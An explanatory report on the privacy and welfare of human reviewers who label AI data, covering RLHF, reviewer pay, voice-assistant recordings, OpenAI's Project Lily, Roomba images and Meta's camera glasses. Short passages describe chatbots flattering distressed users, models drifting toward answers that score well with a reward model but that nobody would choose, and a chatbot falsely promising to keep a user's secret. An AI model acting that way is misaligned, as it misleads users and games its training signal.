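# Privacy and welfare of human reviewers in AI feedback and data labeling

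## Who reviews AI data and how the work is organised

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay large numbers of people to read, watch, rate and label data. Much of that data comes from public sources or other paid workers, but some, such as chatbot conversations, uploaded photos and recordings made by phones, comes from ordinary users. The workers' job titles include annotator, rater, AI trainer and data worker; this report uses "reviewer" for all of them. Developers use the reviewers' judgements to train new models and test existing ones.

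Three groups have a stake in this work. Users care who sees their data, as do bystanders who appear in it without having used the product. Reviewers care about their pay, their health and what they will have to look at. Everyone who relies on the finished model needs the labels to be right. These interests can conflict. If a company removes parts of a conversation to protect the user, the reviewer has less information to judge it by. A developer that lets reviewers skip every disturbing item will have too few labels for the material where a model's mistakes could do the most damage.

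### From a user's device to a label

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the data the company collects when someone uses its chatbot, Gemini, for example to get help with a letter to an employer about an illness. The data includes the prompt, any uploaded file, the answer, the type of device and the person's general location. On a phone, it can also include contacts, call logs and whatever is on the screen. Gemini sometimes starts by accident when a noise resembles "Hey Google", and if it responds, Google treats the audio like any other input.

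Users don't see most of the steps after that. Human reviewers read a subset of chats, some to improve the product and others because they were flagged as a possible breach of the rules or a danger to someone. Users can keep future chats from being reviewed for product improvement by turning off the "Keep activity" setting, but Google still uses reviewers for safety and security. If a user with the setting off sends feedback on an answer, the feedback includes their chats from the last 24 hours.

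Software may then strip out identifying details. Mercor, a company that supplies reviewers to AI developers, also helps businesses sell their work records as training data, and advertises automatic masking of more than 60 categories of sensitive identifiers in those records. Google describes a simpler measure for Gemini, in which it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to vendors, the outside companies that supply reviewers. This doesn't change the text of the chat, so a letter about an illness may well still contain its writer's name.

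Reviewers usually see the conversation and a set of instructions. One worker, under the pseudonym Katya, described her work in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a translated report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mercor had her score chatbot conversations that looked like they came from real people, many of them apparently users in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. On an earlier project, her managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client".

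The label is whatever the reviewer sends back, such as a score, a category, an outline drawn on a picture or a rewritten answer. Gemini's reviewers judge whether a response was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. The labels are then checked. On Katya's first project, other workers reviewed the finished work again. Vendors also commonly give the same item to several people and compare the results, or slip in items whose answers they already know.

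Labels that pass go into training or into a test set, which the developer keeps out of training to measure the model on questions it has not seen. Google keeps the reviewed chats themselves for up to three years, along with related data such as language, device type and location. Users who delete their Gemini history do not delete those copies.

### Four kinds of work

Annotators attach labels to raw material. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025), which draws on data from the vendor Scale AI, describes tasks such as marking the sentiment of a sentence, tracking objects through a video, transcribing speech and picking out a spike in a heart-rate trace. The material can be dull or disturbing. In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP published by Dawn, the Kenyan annotator Ephantus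 Kanyugi described zooming in on crime-scene images to outline the wounds of dead people.

Raters see a prompt and one or more answers from a model, and they return a score, a ranking or a correction. If the prompt came from a real user, the rater also reads that user's side of the conversation.

Red teamers try to get a model to produce something harmful so that the developer can fix the fault, and they submit a record of the attempts that worked. Workers who are suing Scale AI in the United States say they had to converse with a chatbot about topics such as how to poison a person. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but told AFP, as Dawn reported, that it always warns workers of such topics in advance and that they can stop a task at any time.

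Content moderators do a different job, though often for the same employers. They review posts on a platform and decide whether each one breaks the rules. The distinction matters when reading the research, since most studies of psychological harm concern moderators. The jobs overlap in practice, because moderation decisions also form a labelled dataset, and companies train automatic filters on such data.

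### How ratings train a model

Ratings matter because of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first round of training, a language model can continue a piece of text fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful. To make it helpful, the developer has the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and asks a rater which is better. According to Oxford Economics, raters check answers for accuracy, tone, adherence to ethical norms and possible harm.

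A single choice of this kind teaches the model very little, and no company could afford to have people judge every answer the model writes during training. So the developer collects many comparisons and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model gives higher scores to answers people would probably like more. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot towards the answers that scored well. This loop can run a very large number of times without anyone reading the answers.

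The reward model spreads the raters' opinions widely, including their mistakes. If raters tend to pick the confident answer over the correct one, the reward model learns that preference and passes it on to the chatbot. As the chatbot changes, it can also drift towards answers that score well but that no person would have chosen, because the reward model was not trained on ratings of similar answers. Collecting new ratings is one remedy, which is partly why demand for raters continues after the first round.

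Katya's first project is an example of a newer form of the work. Several hundred people were writing questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours. Other people or a model can then use this list, called a rubric, to score a model's attempts point by point.

### Offices and platforms

Some reviewers work for outsourcing firms, often in an office with shifts and supervisors. These firms include Sama, which has run annotation centres in Nairobi; GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that has supplied raters to Google; and TaskUs, which is listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. TaskUs' *2025 Annual Report* gives the company's headcount as about 65,500 people at 31 sites in 13 countries.

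Most of those people are probably not reviewers. Customer service brought in 56% of the company's revenue in 2025. "Trust & Safety", which includes content moderation, brought in 26%, and "AI Services" 18%, up from 14% a year earlier. "AI Services" includes data annotation and support for language models, according to edgar.tools, a site that summarises company filings. If staff were divided like revenue, which is only a guess, roughly 12,000 people would be doing AI work and 17,000 trust and safety. The company's work is concentrated in Asia. The financial site MarketBeat reported that the Philippines accounted for 52% of revenue by place of work in the last quarter of 2025, India for 14% and the United States for 11%.

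The other arrangement is freelance work. Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI's platform Outlier recruit people online and match them to projects. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes such companies as labour middlemen for the AI developers. According to Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide*, workers opt into projects, are paid by the hour and, in the United States, count as independent contractors for tax purposes. There are no set hours. Fortune (2026) reported that some contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

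A project can also end within days. Katya had an interview with an AI system, signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. Two days into the job the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening. The induction call began 45 minutes after she was due to sign, and she worked until she had to sleep.

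### How many reviewers there are, and what they earn

Published headcounts vary widely, mainly because companies tend to count everyone who has ever registered. Mercor advertises more than 5 million experts, but by its own account, in the extract at beSpacific, about 30,000 people work on its platform in a given week. Surge AI's founder estimated that it had more than a million contractors in 2025, according to the industry site AI Engineer, while the investment research firm Sacra puts the number at about 50,000. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 experts. Its subsidiary Outlier claims more than 900,000 in 52 countries and says it has paid out over $600 million. If the Outlier figures are roughly right, its experts have earned less than $700 each on average, and many have probably done very little paid work.

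Oxford Economics has probably produced the most careful estimate for a single country. It found that the industry provided some earnings to nearly 200,000 people in the United States in 2024, along with 9,000 full-time jobs. The estimate corrects for people who work on several platforms, but it relies on one vendor's data and on an estimated US market size of $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion, so the true number could be quite different. AFP puts the worldwide number of workers in the millions.

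Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who interviewed "click workers" from 30 countries, found them mostly young, living in low-wage countries and poorly paid for their level of education, Dawn reported. Workers on the freelance platforms have a different profile. Of 914 American Outlier workers in the Oxford Economics survey, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, and the median age was between 35 and 44. Mercor told Fortune that 80% of the contractors it hired in 2025 were in the United States.

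Pay varies even more than the headcounts. Mercor reports an average contracted rate of $90 an hour, while the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median of $15 among 160 American data workers surveyed. These figures can both be true because Mercor recruits lawyers and doctors, while many of the people the union surveyed did ordinary rating work. Pay also varies widely within a single platform. Outlier's recruitment page, *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, lists up to $15 an hour for generalists, and Outlier offers machine-learning specialists up to $150. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* put the American average across the trade at about $31 an hour in early 2026.

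Advertised rates for the same kind of work also differ by platform. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks vendors' public job boards, listed a median of $90 an hour for red-teaming work open to US residents, with rates ranging from $50 to $150 across platforms. The range for law, medicine and finance was $24 to $300.

However, reviewers' incomes depend on their paid hours as well as the advertised rate. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, which is roughly $930 a week each, or about ten hours' work at $90 an hour. In the union's survey, the median week had 29 paid hours, which works out at $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without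 tasks. In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Outlier workers who counted their unpaid training and meetings said they made between $4 and $7 an hour. These are a handful of people's own estimates, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Workers at the low end of the market are paid by the task. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five platforms from her home in Colombia, told AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. AFP also reported that Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale AI replied that it publishes its pay bands and matches or exceeds the minimum wage in the countries where it operates.

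### Why companies still pay people

Models can now do much of this rating, and developers use them for it. The case for using people is strongest where nothing else can settle whether an answer is good. A model can practise writing software against an automatic check, which tests whether the program runs. As 凤凰网 put it, no objective test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. Somebody who knows the trade has to say what good work looks like, and AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down those standards.

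That demand has continued as models have improved. The best model that Mercor listed in November 2026 scored 27.4% on a benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks built by practising attorneys. The top score on accounting tasks was 71.5%. Mercor sells this kind of expertise and so has an incentive to advertise what models still get wrong, but the scores do show that expert criteria can find faults in very capable systems.

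Oxford Economics made a broader argument in December 2025, that machines remain weak at complex tasks and at abstractions such as sarcasm. This argument will probably get weaker, since the exam scores it cited are a year old, which is a long time in this field. Its other point, that what counts as safe or offensive differs between communities, should hold for longer. A developer who wants to know what people in a given place find acceptable has to ask some of them. A model can predict their answers only because somebody first collected real ones, and somebody has to check now and then that the predictions are still accurate. A second model is poorly suited to checking them if it learned from similar data and makes the same mistakes.

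Some review is for handling problems that users report and has little to do with training. Google says people need to look at these reports to identify the problem, deal with it and pass it on where necessary, and in some cases the law requires this. The reviewer reads the report and the conversation that came with it.

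## Private conversations and voice recordings read by reviewers

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague, and some of those conversations reach reviewers. A user is exposed when a stranger reads a message, sees a photo or hears a recording that the user thought was private, even if the stranger can't work out who the user is.

Reviewers see private data with permission from the company that holds it. This makes exposure to reviewers different from a data breach, in which someone gets data without permission, perhaps by stealing a password. In *Project Lily*, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out that nobody hacked anything and no access control failed when OpenAI's contractors read ChatGPT conversations. A company can end a breach by closing the security hole, but to reduce exposure it has to let reviewers see less or make sure users know that people may read what they write.

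A reviewer with authorised access to a recording still causes a breach by copying it and giving it to someone outside the project, whatever the motive. Some of the best evidence about this work exists only because reviewers showed journalists material from real users.

### Voice assistants in 2019

The practice first drew wide attention in 2019, through three news reports about voice assistants. In April, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people in several countries transcribing and annotating recordings from its assistant, Alexa. Some reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a shift. Two reviewers in Romania heard what they believed was a sexual assault, and said they asked for guidance and were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. Amazon replied that it reviewed an extremely small sample of recordings and had procedures for distressing ones.

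In July the Flemish broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. In 153 of them, or about 15%, nobody had clearly spoken the phrase that starts the device. These accidental recordings included bedroom conversations and work calls. Some speakers mentioned their addresses, which allowed the journalists to find them and play them the clips. Google said reviewers listened to about 0.2% of all recordings. The 15% comes from one contractor's set of clips, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the device started by accident in people's homes.

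Later that month a contractor told The Guardian that reviewers for Apple's assistant, Siri, regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, often after accidental activations. Apple said its reviewers heard less than 1% of daily Siri requests and that the recordings were not linked to users' Apple IDs.

Apple made the largest changes. It suspended its review of recordings, apologised, and resumed only for users who opted in, with its own employees listening instead of contractors. Google paused its review, then asked users to confirm they wanted to take part, and promised to delete more accidental recordings. Amazon continued to review recordings by default but added a setting that let users opt out.

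Users sued Apple and Google over the accidental recordings. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, with up to $20 for each device a claimant owned, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million. Both companies denied wrongdoing and settled without a verdict on whether letting contractors listen was lawful.

A chatbot conversation can run for pages, while a voice clip usually lasts a few seconds. The worst of the 2019 recordings were ones the speaker never meant to make, which better detection of the wake phrase could help prevent. Chatbot users type their messages on purpose, so better detection would not protect someone who writes to a chatbot about an affair.

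### Contractors who read Meta AI chats

In August 2025 Business Insider published accounts from four contractors who had read conversations with Meta AI, the chatbot built into Facebook and Instagram. They had found the work through two vendors, Outlier and Alignerr. The contractors said that users talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or romantic partner, and that some sent it selfies or explicit photos. One contractor, who read thousands of chats a week, estimated that more than half contained personal details. The contractors also said they saw such details more often in Meta's projects than in similar projects for other clients.

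These are recollections from four people, and nobody outside Meta has been able to check their estimate against the chats. We also can't infer from it how common personal details are in Meta AI conversations as a whole, because Meta may have picked out more personal chats for some projects.

Meta's reply gives some reason to think this happened. Fortune (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said the company had strict policies on access to personal data and added, "we intentionally limit what personal information they see". The spokesperson made an exception for projects on "AI personalization", where contractors may see certain personal information as part of the work. A personalised answer takes account of the user's interests or circumstances, and it is hard to see how a rater could judge it without knowing them. Raters on such projects can therefore see personal information as part of the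 task even when every filter works.

Meta also told Fortune that unauthorised sharing or misuse of personal information breaks its rules on any project. This limits what reviewers may do with a chat after reading it, but doesn't help users who object to anyone reading it at all.

### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published a much more detailed account of this work at OpenAI, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). It reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts from ChatGPT users, sometimes along with whole conversations. Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some of the prompts, so the account doesn't rest only on workers' memories. He quoted none of the prompts, to protect his sources.

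A contractor opens a dashboard, chooses a task and reads what a real user wrote. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated. Suppose a woman has written at length about her husband's drinking and asks whether she should leave him. The contractor has to follow her story closely enough to say what help she is asking for, and then reread parts of it to judge which answer suits her best.

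Most of the criteria concern style. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers look for condescension, emojis, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. ChatGPT may say it found information, but it must not pretend to have a human life by starting a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise assess accuracy.

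Users have an interest in this work being done well. Cox mentions several lawsuits that blame the sycophancy of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, for contributing to people's suicides. To learn whether its chatbot flatters distressed users, a developer needs conversations with people in distress. It could pay people to invent some, as developers already do for other kinds of training data, without exposing any user. But invented conversations may not reflect how people write when they are frightened or ashamed, which is when a bad answer could do the most harm.

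#### What the reviewers can see

The dashboard shows no usernames, but it sometimes displays a "user memories summary" above the prompt. ChatGPT can store information about a user between conversations, and the summary outlines what the person has used the chatbot for before. Cox reported that it sometimes includes where they may live and other personal context.

The summary exposes information from outside the chat under review. A user might ask for a dinner recipe, which few people would mind a stranger reading, but the summary above it could mention earlier questions about debt or infertility. A plausible reason for showing it, as in Meta's personalisation projects, is that if ChatGPT used the memories to write its answer, a rater needs them to judge whether it used them well. OpenAI says on a help page current in December 2026 that it shares with its service providers only the minimum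 content they need. By that standard, showing the summary is easier to defend when the rater is judging an answer about what to cook given the user's allergies than when the rater is checking whether an answer has too many emojis.

OpenAI also told Cox that before contractors see conversations, it runs them through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information. It acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. As a second safeguard, the instruction guide tells reviewers to escalate any task with "potential safety concerns" or personal information. This could stop more people from working on the chat, but the reviewer who escalates it has already read at least part of it.

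Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's safety review, in which people look at chats after the company detects that a user may be planning to hurt someone. A user who learned about the safety review from OpenAI's announcements might reasonably have concluded that nobody would read an ordinary conversation about a marriage or an illness.

#### How many chats, and who knew

If 500 contractors each read 40 ChatGPT chats a day, five days a week, they would read about 100,000 a week, or roughly five million a year. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so a regular user would have about a 0.6% chance of having a chat read in a given year. Only the number of users is a published figure, and the others are guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Still, the estimate suggests that any particular person is unlikely to have a chat read in a given year, even though review exposes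 a very large number of people in total.

One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea a contractor might be analysing their conversations. Some users asked ChatGPT in their prompts to keep the contents to itself, which supports this. This evidence comes from real chats and someone who works with them, and no one has offered contrary evidence, but it doesn't measure what users in general believe.

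The workers' own complaints were milder. According to Tech Times UK, one reviewer called the job "very rote" and said the instructions kept changing and often contradicted one another. The job paid more than $50 an hour, which is high for general rating work.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action, saying OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Whether the help pages gave legally sufficient notice is a question of data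 protection law.

Project Lily was not the first programme to use real chats, although Cornelißen considers this new. Meta's contractors were reading them a year earlier, and Google's privacy notice for Gemini openly describes the practice. Cornelißen also considers the programme's size new, which may be right. Project Lily mainly showed the public in detail what such a reviewer sees on screen.

### What the companies tell users, and what happens by default

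OpenAI's help pages contain the relevant facts, though a user may have to read more than one page to find them. In August 2026, a month before the Project Lily report, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explained that the company may train its models on people's conversations but did not mention that people might read them. Someone who knows little about model training could easily take "training" to mean that only software processes the text.

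The December page is much clearer. It lists four reasons why authorised staff and outside service providers may access content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to answer a support request or fix a product fault, to deal with legal matters, and to improve the models. Opting out stops only the last. OpenAI says it logs all such access and trains its authorised personnel in privacy and security before they get access. The page also tells users not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used".

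That warning is fair but hard to follow. A person who asks ChatGPT about a rash, a dismissal or a custody dispute has to share sensitive details to get a useful answer.

The default setting matters more than the warning, because many people never change it. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says data sharing is on by default for personal accounts, including the paid Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off with a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI does not train on conversations from business and education accounts unless the organisation chooses to share them. A lawyer who discusses the same case on a company account and a personal one therefore gets different protection by default.

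Opting out also leaves several gaps:

- It applies only to new conversations, so it doesn't withdraw anything the user wrote before.
- A user who has opted out but clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer may send the entire conversation to training.
- Voice conversations have a separate control.
- Deleting a chat normally removes it from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, but not if the company has already stripped its identifying details and separated it from the account.

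The second of these probably surprises people most often, since a thumbs-down looks like a comment on one answer. Google's rules for Gemini leave similar gaps for feedback and deleted chats. Once either company has unlinked a chat from the user's account, it may be unable to find its copy to delete it.

Temporary Chat is the simplest way for ChatGPT users to avoid this kind of review. OpenAI does not use these chats to improve its models, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If a user saves one, it becomes a regular chat and the account's usual settings apply.

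Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models too. Constantin reported that the company said it reviews chats only from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first. TechCrunch reported that when Anthropic introduced the setting in 2025, existing users saw a large "Accept" button with the training switch below it in smaller print, already on. Some users who accepted probably did not choose the setting deliberately, which would weaken the protection it gives them.

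Google is the most direct of the three with ordinary users. Gemini displays a line saying that humans review some saved chats, which people can understand without knowing what a model is or how training works. But like OpenAI, Google leaves users to find the setting and turn it off.

The chatbot companies have not followed the example Apple set in 2019, when it asked users for permission first and used only its own staff as reviewers. One likely reason is that they want a large and varied set of conversations. If only volunteers contributed, developers would have fewer chats, and volunteers may differ from other users, particularly in what they are willing to discuss.

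### When a user asks the chatbot to keep a secret

The prompts that ask ChatGPT for secrecy help clarify what counts as exposure. A woman might type that she stole money from her sister years ago and has told nobody, then ask the chatbot to keep it secret. A contractor in another country could read the message without seeing a username, rate four possible answers and move on to the next task.

If privacy matters only because other people might gossip about us, blackmail us or sack us, then removing her username solved most of the problem. The contractor doesn't know who she is and will have read dozens of other chats by the evening. She will never learn that anyone read her chat, and neither will her sister.

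But people also object to strangers watching or overhearing them when nothing comes of it. Someone who learns that a stranger listened through the wall of their hotel room is not much comforted to hear that the stranger never caught their name, because they have still lost the ability to decide who knows. The woman chose to tell a machine, perhaps because it wasn't a person, and now a person knows what she did. This is exposure under the definition given earlier, which seems right. The exposure is less dangerous without her username because anyone who reads the confession is less likely to connect it to her, but her message might still name the sister, and a memories summary might name the town.

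A better objection is that we can't be sure what she meant. She may share the account with her husband and want the chatbot not to mention the money again, in which case her request isn't evidence of whether she expected strangers to read it. Or she may have read OpenAI's warning and decided to take the risk. If so, she wasn't exposed in this sense, even though the contractor saw the same words.

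The answer depends on what she believed, even though the contractor would see the same thing on the screen either way. This helps to explain why the two usual remedies, clear notice and removing names, don't replace each other. Clear notice lets her decide whether to confess, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from recognising her if she does. Removing names makes recognition less likely, but she would be just as mistaken about who is reading. The notice doesn't help her sister, who never opened the chatbot and had no say in what it was told.

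A promise from ChatGPT to keep a user's secret would be false if a contractor might later read the conversation. Under the Project Lily guide, answers should be accurate and "appropriately warm", and a reviewer could easily mistake a reassuring promise for warmth. But a reviewer who has just read the secret is unusually well placed to see that the promise is false and mark the answer down.

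## Camera footage and people who never agreed to be filmed

The woman who told a chatbot about stealing from her sister also revealed something about the sister, but a reviewer could learn only what the woman typed. A camera captures far more about other people. If the woman's husband wears camera glasses to dinner at the sister's house, a reviewer could see the sister's face, her kitchen and the letters on her table.

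The bystander problem is that a device's owner can agree to its settings for themselves, but not for anyone else in the frame. The husband may have read and accepted the settings on his glasses, but the sister hasn't agreed to anything. She has no account with the company that made the glasses, so she has no setting to turn off or history to delete, and she may not know that he recorded anything. If the company asked permission before reviewing recordings, as Apple has done since 2019, it would ask the husband rather than her.

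People have long photographed one another without asking, and mostly we put up with it. Those pictures usually stay with the photographer and a few friends. But when a company uses a picture for training, it may pay a stranger to study the picture closely enough to name what is in it.

### The Roomba test images

In 2020, iRobot used development versions of its Roomba J7 robot vacuum to collect images inside people's homes, then sent the images to Scale AI for labelling, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). Annotators in Venezuela labelled the objects in the images, and some also shared at least 15 of them, including one of a woman on the toilet and one of a child, in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord.

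MIT Technology Review obtained the images and broke the story in December 2022. Shortly after the magazine first asked about them, iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. iRobot said the images came from employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, argued that the company needed such images to teach the vacuum to recognise objects.

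About half a dozen testers showed MIT Technology Review what they had signed. The magazine's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that the main agreement let iRobot use their images for "machine learning and object detection" but never mentioned that people would look at them. iRobot replied that tests designed to collect images for annotation had extra terms.

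The woman on the toilet was a tester, so her case depends on what she had agreed to. The child is a clearer example of a bystander. iRobot encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, "including children", from any space where the robot was working. Testers ran the vacuum several times a week for weeks in return for gift cards worth $30 to $120. It's hard to imagine a family keeping a toddler out of the vacuum's way every time. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected that the arrangement left one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home".

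A tester's signature may have covered their own young children, since a parent can often consent for a child, but it could not cover a flatmate, a cleaner or a visiting grandmother. These testers were volunteers who had signed several documents before the robot arrived, which is more than most gadget buyers do. If their consent still did not cover everyone filmed, consent will probably work even less well for a product on general sale.

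One tester, who works in IT and knew that people would tag his videos, objected only to a system that let a contractor export them. Tighter security could have prevented that leak, but the annotators would still have seen footage of someone's child.

### What annotators saw through Meta's glasses

Meta sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. They look much like ordinary glasses, and wearers can talk to Meta AI through them and ask about whatever is in view. The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten worked with the Kenyan freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa on a published investigation into how Meta trains that assistant. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* gives the publication date as 27 February 2026.

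Annotators at Sama's office in Nairobi, who labelled images and video from the glasses, told the reporters they had seen wearers and others having sex, undressing and using the toilet, as well as people's bank details. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," said one, quoted in Fortune (2026). Another thought the people in such clips didn't know about them, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

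That is a guess about what strangers were thinking, but a sensible one, because if the wearer didn't know the camera was on, other people in the room probably didn't either. We can't tell from the accounts how much of the footage was intimate, since people remember shocking clips better than ordinary ones. But Meta has not denied that people look at such material. It told the BBC that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, to improve the product.

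#### Which features send footage

The footage comes from the AI assistant, according to the technology site UploadVR. When a wearer asks "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?", the glasses take a picture so the assistant can answer. In the United States and Canada, a feature called Live AI lets the wearer hold a continuous conversation about their surroundings, which can involve video clips.

UploadVR suspects that many of the intimate images were taken by accident. The glasses may detect "Hey Meta" when nobody said it, and these false activations are far more likely to result in a picture since Meta changed the assistant to respond to more natural questions.

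Hamburg's data protection authority ran the best test of this, taking apart a first-generation pair and trying it in a laboratory. *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the investigators found false starts to be rare. Words such as "metamorphosis" could trigger the glasses, but the software could generally detect the mistake and stop recording.

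Even rare accidents could produce many recordings, because Meta sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. If each pair started by mistake once a year and failed to stop itself one time in ten, there would be about 700,000 accidental recordings a year. Both rates are guesses, and only some of the recordings would include a picture. Other clips could come from wearers who start a Live AI session on purpose and forget to end it.

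#### How well the blurring worked

Accounts of the case disagree about whether the annotators could see faces. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reported that nobody anonymised the footage before review. The Swedish newspapers reported, more carefully, that software blurs faces automatically but sometimes leaves them visible. Meta told the BBC that it first filters the data to protect people's privacy, for example by blurring faces.

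The Swedish version is preferable because its reporters interviewed the annotators themselves, and because it fits Meta's description of its own process. However, the software's failure rate is missing. If the software missed one face in a hundred, which would be respectable, an annotator who saw 300 faces in a shift would still see three strangers' faces clearly every day, and some of those strangers would be in their bedrooms.

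#### What Meta's terms said

Meta advertised the glasses as built "with your privacy in mind". The Decoder compared that claim with the terms for the AI features. Meta promised in its privacy policy to store voice recordings for product improvement only with the wearer's active consent. But the assistant has to process speech, text, images and sometimes video to work. Wearers can't turn that processing off, and Meta may share the data with third parties.

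Fortune, however, reported that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. Both reports could be right if Meta distinguishes between using a picture to answer a question about a plant, which every user of the assistant has to accept, and keeping the picture for training, which needs the wearer's agreement. Neither report establishes which use applied to the clips that reached Nairobi.

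The difference matters a good deal to wearers who thought they had said no, but much less to the other people in the footage, because Meta offers them neither choice.

The annotator is often the first person to notice that someone in a clip is undressed and seems unaware of the camera. According to The Next Web, annotators at Sama had no way to flag footage they believed had captured someone without consent, and risked their jobs if they refused the work. OpenAI, by comparison, tells reviewers in its Project Lily guide to escalate tasks that contain personal information. A similar rule at Sama, with a button to delete the clip, could have kept such footage from a second annotator and out of the training data.

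### Whether people nearby can tell

Meta's main safeguard for bystanders is a small light on the frame that comes on when the camera is recording. The Hamburg investigators concluded that people can't rely on it. Whether a bystander notices the light depends on distance, angle and how bright the surroundings are. On second-generation glasses, the light doesn't come on when the wearer is talking to Meta AI about what is around them rather than taking a photo or video.

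This is a serious gap because images apparently reach reviewers through questions to the assistant. A bystander who knows to check the light could see that it is off and still have their image shown to an annotator.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, reached a similar view in *Smart glasses*. It pointed out that people can't easily tell the glasses from ordinary ones, and that the lights have a limited range and are missing for some uses. An EU watchdog has called for clearer signals, according to the headline of AFP's *EU watchdog says smart glasses must give 'clear warnings' when recording*.

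A brighter light that came on for every use would be a real improvement, because people could turn away, leave or ask the wearer to stop. But it wouldn't help anyone who was asleep, and a waiter or a bus passenger can't easily leave. People who saw the light also wouldn't know from it that a person in another country might look at the picture.

### The end of the Sama contract

Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April 2026 Sama announced that 1,108 people would lose their jobs after the end of a "major engagement at its Nairobi office" (Associated Press, 2026). The two companies were already defending a lawsuit by former Facebook moderators.

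Sama reportedly told the workers to leave by 22 April, six days later. HapaKenya (2026) reported that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan digital rights group, called such short notice unlawful and a show of contempt for Kenyan law. This is the group's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling. The group said the workers had less than five days' notice, which makes sense if it didn't count the weekend.

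Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards but declined to specify which ones, or when it had made that assessment. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any shortfall. Owuor (2026) reported in *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Nairobi workers after Meta ends contract* that Sama had also tried to keep the contract after receiving notice.

Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers for speaking out. Wambalo described the standards Meta was enforcing as "standards of secrecy". Meta has not responded to that allegation, according to The Next Web.

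The timing supports Wambalo's explanation, but it is the only evidence the public has. Both explanations may also be true. Sama's contracts typically included confidentiality agreements, and Meta could decide that a vendor fails its standards if its staff describe users' footage to journalists. Meta's statement would then be accurate, and the workers would still have lost their jobs because some of them talked. Meta could resolve much of the uncertainty by saying which standard it meant.

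Changing vendors doesn't protect the people in the footage, because annotators somewhere else will see the same kinds of clips unless Meta also changed what it sends out for review.

### What regulators have done

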